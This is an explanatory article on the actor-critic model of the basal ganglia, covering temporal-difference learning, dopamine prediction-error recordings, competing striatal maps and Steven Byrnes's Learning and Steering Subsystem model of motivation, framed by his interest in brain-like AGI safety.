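# The actor-critic model of the basal ganglia and its use in Steven Byrnes's work on brain-like AGI safety

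## The actor-critic algorithm and the dopamine signal

The actor-critic model of the basal ganglia is a theory of how animals learn from reward. In the 1990s, neuroscientists and computer scientists proposed that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, learn by an algorithm already known in computing. One part selects actions, another predicts reward, and the chemical messenger dopamine carries the error signal that trains both. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, adopted a modified version of the theory because he worries about future machines. If programmers ever build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the brain's principles of learning, they will have to write down what counts as reward. Byrnes argues in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that nobody yet knows what to write so that the AGI will care whether people live or die. He needs an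 account of how motivation works because, as he puts it in *“Intro to brain-like-AGI safety” series halfway point*, the biggest risk of accidents comes from AGIs whose motivation points in an unintended direction.

### Learning from delayed reward

Reinforcement learning is learning from signals of how good an outcome was, without being told the right action. In supervised learning, by contrast, a teacher supplies the correct answer, so the learner can see how its own answer was wrong. A score of six out of ten doesn't show what to change, so a reinforcement learner has to try alternatives and compare their scores.

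Reward also tends to come late. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) gives the example of a rat that takes a wrong turn in a maze and may not reach the dead end until many steps later. Nothing at the dead end shows which turn was the mistake. Computer scientists call this the temporal credit assignment problem. A learner that strengthened only actions that bring immediate reward would learn nothing from most of its moves, and it might take small rewards in ways that made it miss larger ones.

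The basal ganglia help the brain select actions and learn from reward. Their main input structure, the striatum, has a dorsal (upper) and a ventral (lower) part, and it receives signals from the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. According to *Models of basal ganglia*, a single spiny neuron in the striatum receives nearly 20,000 different cortical inputs. The striatum also receives fibres from dopamine neurons in two midbrain areas, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. These neurons fire at a low steady rate, and brief rises and dips around that rate produce what neuroscientists call phasic dopamine.

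The computer scientist Andrew Barto wrote the standard explanation of the algorithm for neuroscientists. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, begins with the quantity that the learner should maximise. Time runs in small steps, and r(t) is the reward at step t. From step t onward the learner wants as much as it can get of

r(t+1) + γr(t+2) + γ²r(t+3) + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less than earlier ones. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters, and as γ approaches 1 the delay matters less. The critic is the part of the learner that predicts this discounted sum of future rewards. Its prediction from the present situation, P(t), is the value of that situation.

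Predicting a single reward one step ahead is easy: make the prediction, wait a step, compare. The sum above has no end, so the same method would mean waiting forever before the first correction. Barto's solution, which comes from Richard Sutton's doctoral work in the early 1980s, starts from two neighbouring predictions. If both are correct, then

P(t−1) = r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …

P(t) = r(t+1) + γr(t+2) + γ²r(t+3) + …

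Everything after the first term of the upper line is just γ times the lower line. So

P(t−1) = r(t) + γP(t)

Barto calls this the consistency condition. Correct predictions always satisfy it and, less obviously, predictions that satisfy it at every step must be correct. A question about the indefinite future thus becomes a check that the learner can make from one moment to the next. The amount by which two neighbouring predictions fail the check is the reward prediction error, also called the temporal-difference (TD) error:

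δ(t) = r(t) + γP(t) − P(t−1)

That is, the reward received plus the new value, minus the value predicted a moment earlier.

The learner can use a later guess to correct an earlier one because the later guess comes with a fact, the reward r(t). Barto likens the procedure to "the blind being led by the slightly less blind". It converges on correct predictions under fairly general conditions. Situations have to recur, and the learner's senses have to distinguish situations that have different futures. Barto also assumes that the learner's way of acting stays fixed while it learns to predict, which is an idealisation, since the system's purpose is to change how it acts.

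### One error for two learners

In Barto's network the critic is a single unit. It multiplies each input x by a weight v and adds up the results to get P. One input might be active whenever a certain light is on, for instance. After each step the critic adjusts every weight:

change in v = η × δ(t) × x(t−1)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the adjustment. Inputs that were active a moment ago, and so contributed to the prediction, take the credit or the blame. Silent inputs keep their weights.

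The other part of the learner, the actor, has one unit for each possible action, again with weighted inputs. The units compete, and the most active one determines what the learner does. Its weights w then change by almost the same rule,

change in w = ζ × δ(t) × x(t−1)

with a learning rate ζ of its own, while the units that lost the competition keep theirs.

The prediction error δ can train both the critic and the actor. A positive δ means that the outcome was better than the critic predicted, so the critic's prediction should rise. It also means that the action led to a better result than the learner's usual behaviour in that situation, so the actor should become more likely to choose it again. A negative δ calls for the opposite changes, and a δ of zero calls for none. The actor doesn't need to look ahead, because the critic's value for the new situation already includes the rewards expected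 to follow. For example, a chess move that wins nothing but turns a poor position into a good one immediately produces a positive δ.

The critic and the actor differ in the conditions under which a synapse, the junction between two neurons, changes strength. A critic synapse changes when the error signal coincides with recent activity in the incoming fibre, which Barto calls a two-factor rule. An actor synapse follows a three-factor rule, in which the receiving neuron must also have been active, because only that activity marks its action as the chosen one. Without the third factor, a better-than-expected outcome would strengthen every action the situation might have prompted, including those the animal did not take. Both kinds of synapse also need a short-lived local memory, which Barto calls eligibility, because the error signal arrives slightly later than the activity it applies to. The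 striatum has a plausible site for this learning, since dopamine fibres there form synapses on the same tiny spines that receive input from the cortex, as Schultz and colleagues pointed out in 1997.

To account for the reward r(t), Barto divides the critic in two. A fixed critic, wired in by evolution and unchanged by experience, assigns a number to whatever the senses currently register, inside the body as well as outside. An adaptive critic learns the values and computes the error. For example, the fixed critic scores sugar on the tongue as good, and the adaptive critic learns to value the rustle of the wrapper because sugar has followed it. In a real animal the fixed critic's scores vary with motivational state, so water scores higher when the animal is thirsty, but Barto holds that state constant for simplicity.

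The mathematics does not determine what the fixed critic should reward. An engineer can give it any rule, and the rest of the system will learn to pursue whatever that rule rewards. Byrnes's concern about AGI starts from this freedom, and what he calls the Steering Subsystem is similar to Barto's fixed critic but much larger.

Barto writes that it is a mistake to equate the actor with the animal and the actor's environment with the animal's surroundings. The actor and critic are both inside the animal, and the actor's environment can include other parts of the brain. An action therefore need not be a movement. In the companion model that Barto built with Houk and Adams, the actor's outputs are signals to the frontal cortex, and movement comes only further downstream. He also expects a brain to contain many actor-critic units, only some of which directly control visible behaviour.

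### A worked example

Suppose an animal sees a cue, waits one step, and then gets a drop of juice worth 1. We can set γ = 1 because each trial ends, so the sum of rewards stays finite. The learning rate is 0.5 and all values start at 0. The cue comes at unpredictable moments, so the value just before it stays at 0.

On trial one, there is no error at the cue or during the wait, since every value is 0 and no reward has arrived. At the juice, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the critic raises the value of the wait to 0.5. On trial two, moving from the cue, with value 0, to the wait, with value 0.5, produces an error of 0.5 before the juice arrives, which raises the value of the cue to 0.25. The juice then exceeds the prediction by only 0.5, which raises the value of the wait to 0.75. On trial three, the cue itself produces an error for the first time.

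| Trial | Error at cue | Error at wait | Error at juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| After full learning | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After full learning, juice omitted | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The errors add up to 1 in every trial with juice, so learning only moves the surprise back to the earliest moment at which the animal could know that juice is coming. That moment is the cue, because nothing earlier predicts the cue. When the juice fails to arrive, the value falls from 1 to 0 with no reward to make up for it, and the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. This error comes entirely from the expectation, since nothing has happened in the outside world at that moment.

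An actor would learn alongside the critic. Barto describes a monkey that has to reach for a morsel, pick it up and bring it to its mouth. The first success strengthens only the last movement. On later successes, the error occurs a step earlier and strengthens the movement before that.

### Recordings from dopamine neurons

Wolfram Schultz and his co-workers in Fribourg had been recording from single dopamine neurons in monkeys since the 1980s. *Responses of Monkey Dopamine Neurons to Reward and Conditioned Stimuli* (Schultz, Apicella and Ljungberg, 1993) reports recordings from 239 such neurons while two macaques learned, in three stages, to touch whichever of two levers a light had indicated. Half a second after a correct touch, the monkey received a drop of apple juice. While the monkeys were still learning a task, 19 of 76 neurons (25%) fired a burst when the juice came. Once they had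 mastered it, only 14 of 163 (9%) did. The researchers also recorded nine of the juice-responsive neurons during trials in which the monkey touched the wrong lever and got nothing. In all nine, firing fell by an average of 59% at the time the juice would have come.

One likely reason that only a quarter of the neurons responded is that both monkeys had already learned a simpler lever task for a similar reward, so the juice was never a complete surprise. *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning* (Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski, 1996) describes earlier recordings from the same laboratory that found much larger fractions. When monkeys reached into a covered box on their own initiative, more than 80% of the neurons fired as the hand touched food. When the box's door opened first as a signal that food was available, 77% fired at the opening and did not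 respond to the touch.

The 1993 experiment also contains a result that I find hard to explain by reward alone.

In one of the tasks, a first light showed which lever to touch, and a second light, exactly one second later, signaled the animal to move. Of 35 neurons recorded after learning, 17 responded to the first light and only 3 to the second. In another task, the second light followed after a delay that varied randomly between 2.5 and 3.5 seconds, and 36 of 73 neurons responded to it. Juice followed the second light in both tasks. The difference makes sense if the neurons register prediction errors, since a light that the animal can time exactly produces no such error.

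In 1993 Schultz and colleagues interpreted their results in terms of attention and motivation. The TD interpretation came from theorists, whose first paper on it was rejected seven times before it was published in 1996, according to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society. In that paper Montague and colleagues proposed that dopamine neurons receive two kinds of input, one for reward and one for the change in predicted reward, and that their firing above or below the resting rate equals r(t) + V(t) − V(t−1), where V is value. This is the TD error with γ = 1.

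They then simulated the training of a monkey, with a light at step 41 of each trial and juice at step 54. Over about 60 trials the peak in the model's output moved from the juice to the light, and withholding the juice on occasional trials produced a dip. As in the worked example, the error passed through the wait between light and juice, but it was spread thinly over many steps. An experimenter would therefore probably see one burst fade at the juice and another grow at the light, rather than a single burst creeping backwards. The model also reproduced the contrast between the two kinds of second light.

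The following year, Schultz and colleagues compared three recordings. Unexpected juice produced a burst of firing. After training, the light produced the burst and the juice produced no response. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped when the juice was due, more than a second after the light and with no other stimulus in between. These results match the pattern in the table: 1 at the juice before learning, 1 at the cue and 0 at the juice afterwards, and −1 for an omission. Negative responses are harder to measure, though, because the firing rate can fall much less than it can rise. The neurons in the 1993 study fired about 4.5 times a second at rest and about 15 times a second in a burst at the juice.

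The weakest part of the model is how it represents time. To predict when juice will come, the simulation gives every moment after the light a separate input with its own weight, and the 1997 paper acknowledges that virtually nothing was known about how the brain might do this. The 1996 model predicted that juice delivered early would cause a burst at the new time and a dip at the old one, but later recordings showed the burst without the dip. Montague and colleagues had said in advance that the dip depended on how the model represents time and that the burst did not, so the failure counts against the representation of time more than against the error signal. Other findings fit the model less easily. For example, *What does dopamine mean?* (Berke, 2018) reviews evidence that dopamine also conveys motivational value and promotes movement.

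Even where the match is good, it supports the critic more than the actor. A system that predicted reward without selecting actions could produce all three of the juice results, and the 1996 simulation of the lever task left out how the monkey learns what to do. The 1997 paper suggests that the same signal could teach an animal to repeat actions that coincide with a rise in dopamine and avoid those that coincide with a dip, but this was not tested in the recordings. Because the actor and critic receive the same error in Barto's scheme, the recordings also can't be used to locate them in the brain, which requires evidence from the striatum itself.

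## Evidence for an actor and a critic in the striatum

An actor and a critic that receive the same error signal differ in two ways that experiments can detect. The critic's predictions must reach the dopamine neurons, which use them to compute the error, while the actor's signals must reach the circuits that control behaviour. The critic can also learn whenever the animal might receive a reward, whereas the actor learns only when the animal chooses what to do. Neuroscientists have used both differences to look for the actor and the critic in the striatum, and have proposed two maps of where each is located.

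### Striosomes and matrix

The dorsal striatum contains small islands of tissue called striosomes, and a larger region called the matrix surrounds them. In 1995, Houk, Adams and Barto made the first attempt to map the actor-critic model onto this anatomy, proposing that the striosomes are the critic and the matrix is the actor.

In their model, the dopamine neurons have three inputs, one for each term of the TD error. The lateral hypothalamus excites them when a reward arrives, which supplies r(t). The striosomes excite them briefly by an indirect route through the subthalamic nucleus, another part of the basal ganglia, and this supplies the new value P(t). The striosomes also inhibit them directly and for longer, which subtracts the old value P(t−1). Joel, Niv and Ruppin (2002) describe the model in detail in *Actor–critic models of the basal ganglia*.

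When an animal has learned that a light predicts juice, the light activates the striosomes, and the brief excitation produces a burst of dopamine. The slower inhibition is still present when the juice arrives, and it cancels the excitation from the hypothalamus, so the juice produces no dopamine response. The model doesn't explain the dip in dopamine when the juice fails to arrive, because the inhibition lasts too long to mark the exact moment when the juice was due. Later modellers added timing mechanisms to fix this. Houk and colleagues described the actor only in outline, as a loop from the matrix through the thalamus to the frontal cortex.

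Joel and colleagues objected that the brain's wiring does not fit the model. The evidence that striosomes and dopamine neurons connect in both directions came from rats and covered only a small group of dopamine neurons. In primates, no evidence showed which compartment the connections came from. The route through the subthalamic nucleus seemed to start in the matrix, so the striosomes probably couldn't supply the excitation the model needs.

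Another of their objections, about timing, applies to any group of striatal neurons that might serve as this kind of critic. The inhibitory route is direct, but the excitatory route crosses at least two inhibitory synapses, so the inhibition should arrive first. The dopamine neurons would then receive P(t−1) − P(t), which has the wrong sign. A light that predicted juice would suppress their firing instead of increasing it.

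The striosome map is still in some use despite these objections. For example, *Causal Evidence for Induction of Pessimistic Decision-Making in Primates* treats striosomes as the critic. Joel and colleagues pointed to the ventral striatum, which sends inhibitory fibres to most of the dopamine system and contains many neurons that respond to rewards and to cues for reward. They suggested that the prefrontal cortex might supply the new value directly and the old value through the ventral striatum.

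### A ventral critic and a dorsal actor

The second map makes the ventral striatum the critic and the dorsal striatum the actor. Takahashi, Schoenbaum and Niv (2008) set out the anatomical case in *Silencing the critics*. The ventral striatum receives input from the amygdala and the hippocampus, which can carry information about the current situation and its emotional significance. It also projects to the dopamine neurons that project back to it and to those that supply the dorsal striatum. A critic needs both projections because its values have to enter both the error that trains it and the error that trains the actor.

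O'Doherty, Dayan and colleagues (2004), in *Dissociable Roles of Ventral and Dorsal Striatum in Instrumental Conditioning*, tested this map in people using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. Participants chose between two abstract patterns on each trial. In some trials, one pattern brought fruit juice 60% of the time and the other 30%. Neutral trials used the same probabilities but a tasteless liquid. In a matched control task, the computer chose and participants only indicated which pattern it had picked. Participants could predict juice and had to respond in both tasks, but they made the choice only in the first.

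When juice was possible, participants chose the better pattern 1.92 times as often as the worse one, close to the 2:1 ratio of the probabilities. They showed no preference on neutral trials. The evidence that they learned in the control task is weaker. By the second block they responded faster when juice was possible, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.054).

The researchers used a reinforcement learning model to calculate the prediction error at each point, then looked for brain regions whose activity rose and fell with it. Activity in the ventral striatum followed the prediction error in both tasks. Activity in the anterior caudate nucleus, part of the dorsal striatum, followed it when people chose (z = 3.84, where z is the distance from no effect in standard deviations). The researchers found no such activity there when the computer chose, even with a more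 lenient threshold. A direct comparison showed a stronger response in the choice task (z = 3.78), which is better evidence that the tasks differ than a significant result in only one of them.

The map predicts this result, because a critic should learn about the patterns no matter who picks them, while an actor has nothing to learn from the computer's choices. But the evidence is correlational, so it can't show that either region is necessary for learning. Striosomes are also too small for the scanner to resolve, so the dorsal striatum could have a critic in its striosomes that wasn't detected.

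Another problem is that O'Doherty and colleagues found their actor signal in the caudate. Takahashi and colleagues report that later evidence restricts the actor to the dorsolateral striatum, which corresponds to the putamen in primates. They link the dorsomedial striatum, which corresponds to the caudate, to goal-directed choice, in which an animal considers the particular outcome of an action. A standard actor-critic cannot do this, because its actor stores only a tendency to act.

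### Switching off each part in rats

In *Separate neural substrates for skill learning and performance*, Atallah, Lopez-Paniagua and colleagues (2007) trained rats to choose between two odours in a Y-shaped maze. The rats had three training sessions of 20 trials each, then a test. Some received injections of muscimol, which temporarily stops neurons from firing and so can test whether a region is necessary. Others received AP-5, which blocks a common form of synaptic change.

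Rats given either drug in the ventral striatum during training performed worse at the test, when they were no longer drugged. AP-5 given only before the test did not reduce accuracy, so AP-5 during training had interfered with learning rather than with the use of what the rats had learned.

The results differed in the dorsal striatum. Rats with muscimol there scored only 54% in their last training session, close to chance, but 83% in the test without the drug. They did as well as control rats on the first five test trials, so they had already learned the task before the test. AP-5 in the dorsal striatum during training did not significantly affect learning.

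That is a serious problem for the second map, because Barto's actor learns by changing its own synapses, so a drug that prevents those changes should prevent the actor from learning. Atallah and colleagues concluded that the ventral striatum is a "director", which learns what the task requires and guides the dorsal striatum without training it. They left the role of critic to the dopamine neurons. It is uncertain how the director would guide the dorsal striatum, but they suggested it could act through the orbitofrontal cortex or by influencing dopamine.

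The injections reached the central dorsal striatum and the rats performed one task, so the result may not hold for the whole region. A later mouse experiment in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) gave the opposite result in the tail of the striatum, its rear end. Injecting the same drug there impaired learning in mice that were being trained to respond to sounds, but did not affect mice that already knew the task. Some parts of the striatum outside the ventral region do seem to store what an animal learns about its actions.

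Takahashi and colleagues looked for an actor and a critic in recordings they first published in 2007. Their rats learned to respond to an odour that signalled sucrose and to hold back from one that signalled bitter quinine. In rats without cocaine, neurons in the ventral striatum began to distinguish the odours before the rats responded accurately, while neurons in the dorsolateral striatum did so only as accuracy improved. One would expect this order if a critic trains an actor. However, the ventral neurons fired more to the quinine odour, which is odd for a signal of predicted reward. Takahashi and colleagues attribute this to quinine mattering more to the rats.

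Other rats had received cocaine one to three months earlier. Their ventral neurons as a group no longer distinguished the odours, while their dorsolateral neurons distinguished them slightly more strongly than normal. These rats learned new pairs of odours but often failed to adjust when the experimenters swapped the odours' meanings.

Cocaine may have left the critic assigning the same value to every situation. The two value terms in the TD error would then cancel, leaving only the immediate reward. The actor could still learn this task from that reward, because each action brought its outcome immediately. But the reward would also keep strengthening the same habit, since no prediction would cancel it, which might explain why the rats had trouble with reversals. Alternatively, cocaine may have damaged the error signal itself, and a different system may have taught the rats. Takahashi and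 colleagues propose recording from dopamine neurons to decide between these explanations. The original task was too easy to show whether the rats needed a working critic.

### How the actor learns from bad outcomes

Barto's actor has one kind of unit, but the striatum has two main kinds of output neuron: direct-pathway neurons, which promote actions, and indirect-pathway neurons, which suppress them. The two kinds have different dopamine receptors. A rise in dopamine strengthens the inputs to direct-pathway neurons that have just been active, while a dip does the same for indirect-pathway neurons. Many models therefore assume that good outcomes teach the direct pathway to promote actions and bad outcomes teach the indirect pathway to suppress them.

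*Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* (Lindsey, Markowitz and colleagues, 2025) shows that this doesn't work if the neurons are active in the way the standard models assume. Suppose a mouse goes left instead of right and is punished. According to those models, the direct neurons that promote going left were active during the choice, and so were the indirect neurons that suppress going right. The punishment causes a dip in dopamine, which strengthens the inputs to the active indirect neurons. Next time, the mouse will suppress going right even more strongly, so it may go left again. In simulations, the standard model learned to choose between two actions from rewards for correct choices, but not from punishments for wrong ones.

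A little algebra shows what would fix the problem. For any one action, let D be the activity of the direct neurons that promote it and I the activity of the indirect neurons that suppress it. The tendency to take the action depends on D − I. In the simplest version of the model, a dopamine error δ changes the weights of the direct neurons in proportion to δ × D and those of the indirect neurons in proportion to −δ × I. Subtracting the second from the first gives

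change in (D − I) ∝ δ × (D + I)

So the set of neurons that selects an action differs from the set that must be active to learn about it. For example, to learn that going left was a mistake, the mouse needs activity both in the neurons that promote going left and in those that suppress it.

Lindsey and colleagues propose that the striatum receives a copy of the chosen action, which excites both groups. If the copy excites them equally, D − I stays the same, so the choice doesn't change. But D + I increases, so the dip in dopamine now strengthens the neurons that suppress going left. The copy marks the action that the animal took, as the third factor does in Barto's rule.

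The researchers checked this against recordings from freely moving mice. Just before a movement, the direct neurons associated with it were more active than usual and the indirect neurons were less active. During the movement, both kinds became more active. The same pattern appeared in four mice in which the researchers had recorded both kinds at once. These results support the proposal, but they can't show that the mice would fail to learn without the copy.

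The copy also lets the striatum learn from actions chosen by other parts of the brain, such as the motor cortex. But an ordinary critic's values would then be misleading, because they would depend on the help the striatum was getting. Lindsey and colleagues therefore replace the old value in the error with a prediction for the action the animal took, as in Q-learning. The resulting error matched dopamine recordings from the dorsolateral striatum better than the standard TD error did. If they are right, the actor's teaching signal depends on the action taken as well as the value of the situation.

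### Evidence for several dopamine signals

Real dopamine responses do not follow the rule in the worked example, where the cue eventually gained all the surprise that the juice lost. *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine* (Mollick, Hazy and colleagues, 2020) reviews experiments in which the cue and the reward were more than about four seconds apart. A burst developed at the cue, but the burst at the reward hardly shrank, even after extensive training. When rewards were uncertain, the response to the cue came to match the average reward, while the response to the reward adjusted to the range of possible outcomes.

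A TD model can explain some of this if animals time long delays less accurately, since the reward would then remain partly surprising. Mollick and colleagues' PVLV ("primary value, learned value") model instead divides the critic's work between two systems. The amygdala learns which cues predict reward and drives the burst at the cue. The ventral striatum learns when to expect the reward itself and cancels the burst at that time. If no reward comes, the ventral striatum acts through the lateral habenula to cause a dip.

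The response to the cue can therefore grow without an equal fall in the response to the reward. PVLV also explains why early juice causes a burst but no later dip, which the 1996 TD model got wrong. The frontal cortex maintains the expectation of juice only until the juice arrives, so no expectation remains to cause a dip at the usual time. In *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, Byrnes cites the review by Mollick and colleagues as evidence that dopamine involves more than simple TD learning.

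According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026), dopamine neurons that project to different regions have different genetic profiles and activity patterns, and many do not signal reward prediction errors. The clearest reward prediction errors occur in the pathway from the ventral tegmental area to the ventral striatum. This supports the idea of a critic in the ventral striatum, but it weakens the assumption that the actor in the dorsal striatum receives the same signal.

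Greenstreet and colleagues found a different signal in the tail of the striatum. Their mice heard mostly low or mostly high tones, which indicated whether to go to the left or right port. Dopamine followed reward in the ventral striatum, but in the tail it rose when the mice moved towards the side opposite the recording, and the size of the reward made no significant difference. The response in the tail shrank as the mice learned the task and grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound.

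The researchers call this an action prediction error, the difference between the action taken and how strongly the situation predicted it. To test whether this signal drives learning, they stimulated dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice made their choices. Over a session, the mice became more likely to repeat the choice paired with stimulation. Stimulating the ventral striatum at the same moment did not have this effect.

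A learner with only this signal would repeat whatever it already did, including random guesses. Greenstreet and colleagues therefore added a learner that uses this signal to an ordinary actor-critic. In their simulations, the two together learned faster than the actor-critic alone. The actor-critic first found the rewarded actions, and the second learner then stored them as habits. This fits their finding that inactivating neurons in the tail of the striatum had little effect on beginners but an increasing effect once mice were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time.

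It is also uncertain whether the reward signal is only about reward. The best causal evidence for prediction errors comes from an effect called blocking. If a light already predicts food, an animal learns little about a tone that is later added to the light, because the food is no surprise. Steinberg and colleagues restored learning about the added cue in rats by stimulating their dopamine neurons, as Dudhabhate and Costa describe. Schultz (2024) also points out in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* that monkeys and rodents repeat behaviour that excites their dopamine neurons.

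But these results do not show what the animals learned. In the three experiments in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, researchers activated dopamine neurons while rats learned how events were related. The rats learned which events followed the cues, but the cues did not become valuable in themselves. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* that dopamine release also followed errors in predicting neutral cues. These findings support the general idea that dopamine signals prediction errors, but they conflict with a critic that learns only a single number for future reward.

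### Learning backwards from rewards

In TD learning, the critic looks forward and predicts what will follow a cue. A rival theory replaces this critic with retrospective learning, in which an animal that receives a reward looks back for what came before it. For example, if a tone comes before every reward but only one tone in ten leads to a reward, the chance that a reward follows a tone is 10%, while the chance that a tone preceded a reward is 100%. The main retrospective model of dopamine is ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations).

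*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the strongest evidence for this approach. The researchers taught thirsty mice that a short tone predicted sugar water. One group had 50 trials a day, about 60 seconds apart, while the other had 6 trials a day, about 600 seconds apart.

| Average number of trials before the response appeared | 60-second gap | 600-second gap |
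|---|---|---|
| Dopamine response to the tone | 36 | 3.6 |
| Licking in response to the tone | 94 | 8.8 |

Mice with ten times the gap needed about a tenth as many trials, so both groups took about the same total time to learn. The ratio was similar for gaps of 30 and 300 seconds, which required 176 and 16.7 trials respectively. When the researchers used shocks instead of sugar water, tripling the gap cut the number of trials to about a third. A TD model can match each group if the modeller sets its learning rate by hand, but the standard theory doesn't predict that the rate should be proportional to the time between rewards. The retrospective model that Burke and colleagues use does predict this.

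The two sides also disagree about dopamine ramps. In 2013, researchers found that dopamine release climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, although such a reward should produce no prediction error. Dudhabhate and Costa reply that TD learning can produce ramps if value rises more and more steeply near the goal. But *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* reports that ramps depend on the time between trials. One TD model could explain this only if animals discounted future rewards less when trials were closer together, and it is unclear why they would.

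Defenders of forward prediction can cite an experiment by Qian and colleagues, who gave animals extra rewards after the animals had learned that a cue predicted reward. The animals' response to the cue weakened more when the extra rewards came without warning than when a different cue preceded them. A simple retrospective account predicts no such difference, because the original cue doesn't precede the extra rewards in either case. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* responds that animals may treat the two cues as partly the same. Each cued extra reward would then still follow a familiar kind of cue, which would protect the original association. This is possible, but it means the retrospective theory needs an added assumption to explain the result, just as TD models need added assumptions to explain the ramps.

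## How Byrnes's model explains motivation

The experiments behind these theories use juice, sugar water and shocks, which an animal likes or dislikes from the start. People also work for things that no reflex could detect, such as a university degree or a colleague's respect. Steven Byrnes tries to explain both kinds of motivation with one model. He set it out in "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety", a series of fifteen posts that he wrote in 2022 and last revised in 2026. The model keeps a learned critic and a learned actor, but it moves the actor out of the striatum and adds a large innate system that can override the critic.

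### The Learning and Steering Subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain by whether a part must learn before it is useful. The parts that must learn form his Learning Subsystem, which consists mainly of the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the second post of the series, he proposes that these parts learn from scratch. Their outputs are at first no more helpful to the animal than chance, like those of a neural network with random connection strengths, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. The cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the human brain and the cerebellum about 10%, and Byrnes estimates that over 90% of the brain learns from scratch.

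The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. It works from birth and, like Barto's fixed critic, determines what counts as good. It also has its own senses and reflexes. For example, a circuit in the mouse brainstem detects an approaching bird and makes the mouse run away without the cortex.

Genes can still specify the learning rules of a cortex that learns from scratch, its large-scale wiring and how fast each area learns, so it isn't a blank slate. Learned behaviour also needn't come from the environment. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but doesn't specify how to sing one. The bird learns by trial and error, yet every bird of the species ends up with a similar song.

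Byrnes writes that evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby would probably reject the 90% claim, because they believe evolution built specialised modules into the cortex. People who speak of "evolutionary pretraining" also disagree with him. They compare a newborn's cortex to a neural network that has already had some training and can do useful things immediately.

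Byrnes replies that newborns do have useful innate behaviours, but that the brainstem produces them. He also notes that areas of the cortex that do very different jobs, such as vision and language, have similar structures. One learning algorithm with different inputs would explain this, and he can't see how built-in modules would. His third argument is about granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations before other neurons learn from the mixtures. The cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, and he doubts that a genome of less than a gigabyte could specify each connection. If the connections are random, evolution can't have prepared the neurons that receive the granule cells' signals to interpret them.

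The argument from granule cells is stronger for the cerebellum than for the cortex, where some areas lack them. The evidence from newborns is also hard to interpret, since a baby may have learned something in the womb. A commenter on the post raised the more difficult case of animals that have never seen anything but still have neurons in the visual cortex that respond to lines at particular angles. Byrnes asked whether this would hold without retinal waves, bursts of activity that the eye generates by itself. The commenter answered that blocking the waves disrupts the cortex badly. So the cortex may learn in these animals too, but from signals that evolution arranged, which makes the disagreement about pretraining narrower than it first appears. In a comment on *The short-term predictor*, the fourth post, Byrnes considers a mixed design in which a learning circuit starts with some useful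 settings, and mentions a possible example in fruit flies.

Genetics also provides evidence for the division between the subsystems. In recent maps of the mouse brain, the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the hypothalamus, the brainstem and other deep regions have the most types of neuron. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, use the division to explain this surprising pattern. They argue that a learning system can grow by copying the same few components, whereas each innate drive or reflex needs its own circuit. The pattern fits Byrnes's division well, but it can't show that the cortex starts out useless, because similar cells could still have useful connections at birth. Chen and Macosko also thank Byrnes for inspiring the concept and helping with the writing, so their support isn't fully independent.

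### How the brain keeps or drops a thought

In Byrnes's model, the brain selects thoughts, and actions follow from them. A thought is whatever the cortex is doing at a given moment, including any plan or movement under way.

1. His Thought Generator, which is roughly the cortex, produces a thought: "I'll go and put on my sweater." What he sees and knows limits the options. He can imagine a cat on his desk, for instance, but he can't believe he is looking at one if the desk is empty.
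2. His Thought Assessors, in the striatum and related areas, turn the thought into a scorecard. Each of these hundreds or thousands of circuits predicts one signal of the Steering Subsystem, such as goosebumps, the release of a stress hormone or the taste of something sweet. One of them predicts valence, the overall goodness or badness of the thought. Byrnes calls this prediction the valence guess, and it corresponds to the critic's value.
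3. The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information, such as pain and body temperature, and issues the actual valence.
4. If the actual valence is positive, the thought persists, brings up further thoughts and can control the muscles, so the man stands up. If it is negative, the cortex drops the thought and produces another.
5. Both learned parts then adjust. The Thought Assessors learn to predict their signals better, and the Thought Generator learns to produce thoughts with higher valence. The Thought Generator also improves its model of the world by predicting what the senses will register next.

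The brain can therefore compare options one after another. A man who thinks of going to the gym and then of going to a café can't hold both plans at full strength, because they would need different patterns of activity in the same neurons. If the café has the lower valence, the thought of it fades and the thought of the gym can return. Byrnes bases this mostly on introspection, but also cites hippocampal recordings suggesting that a rat at a fork in a maze imagines the two routes in turn.

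The scorecard solves a problem that arises if the cortex learns its concepts from scratch during life. The genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent a particular concept, so it can't connect them to an innate circuit for shame or fear. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a sympathetic essay on the model, gives the example of a researcher who makes a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He feels ashamed, although nothing in his brainstem represents "scientist" or "admire".

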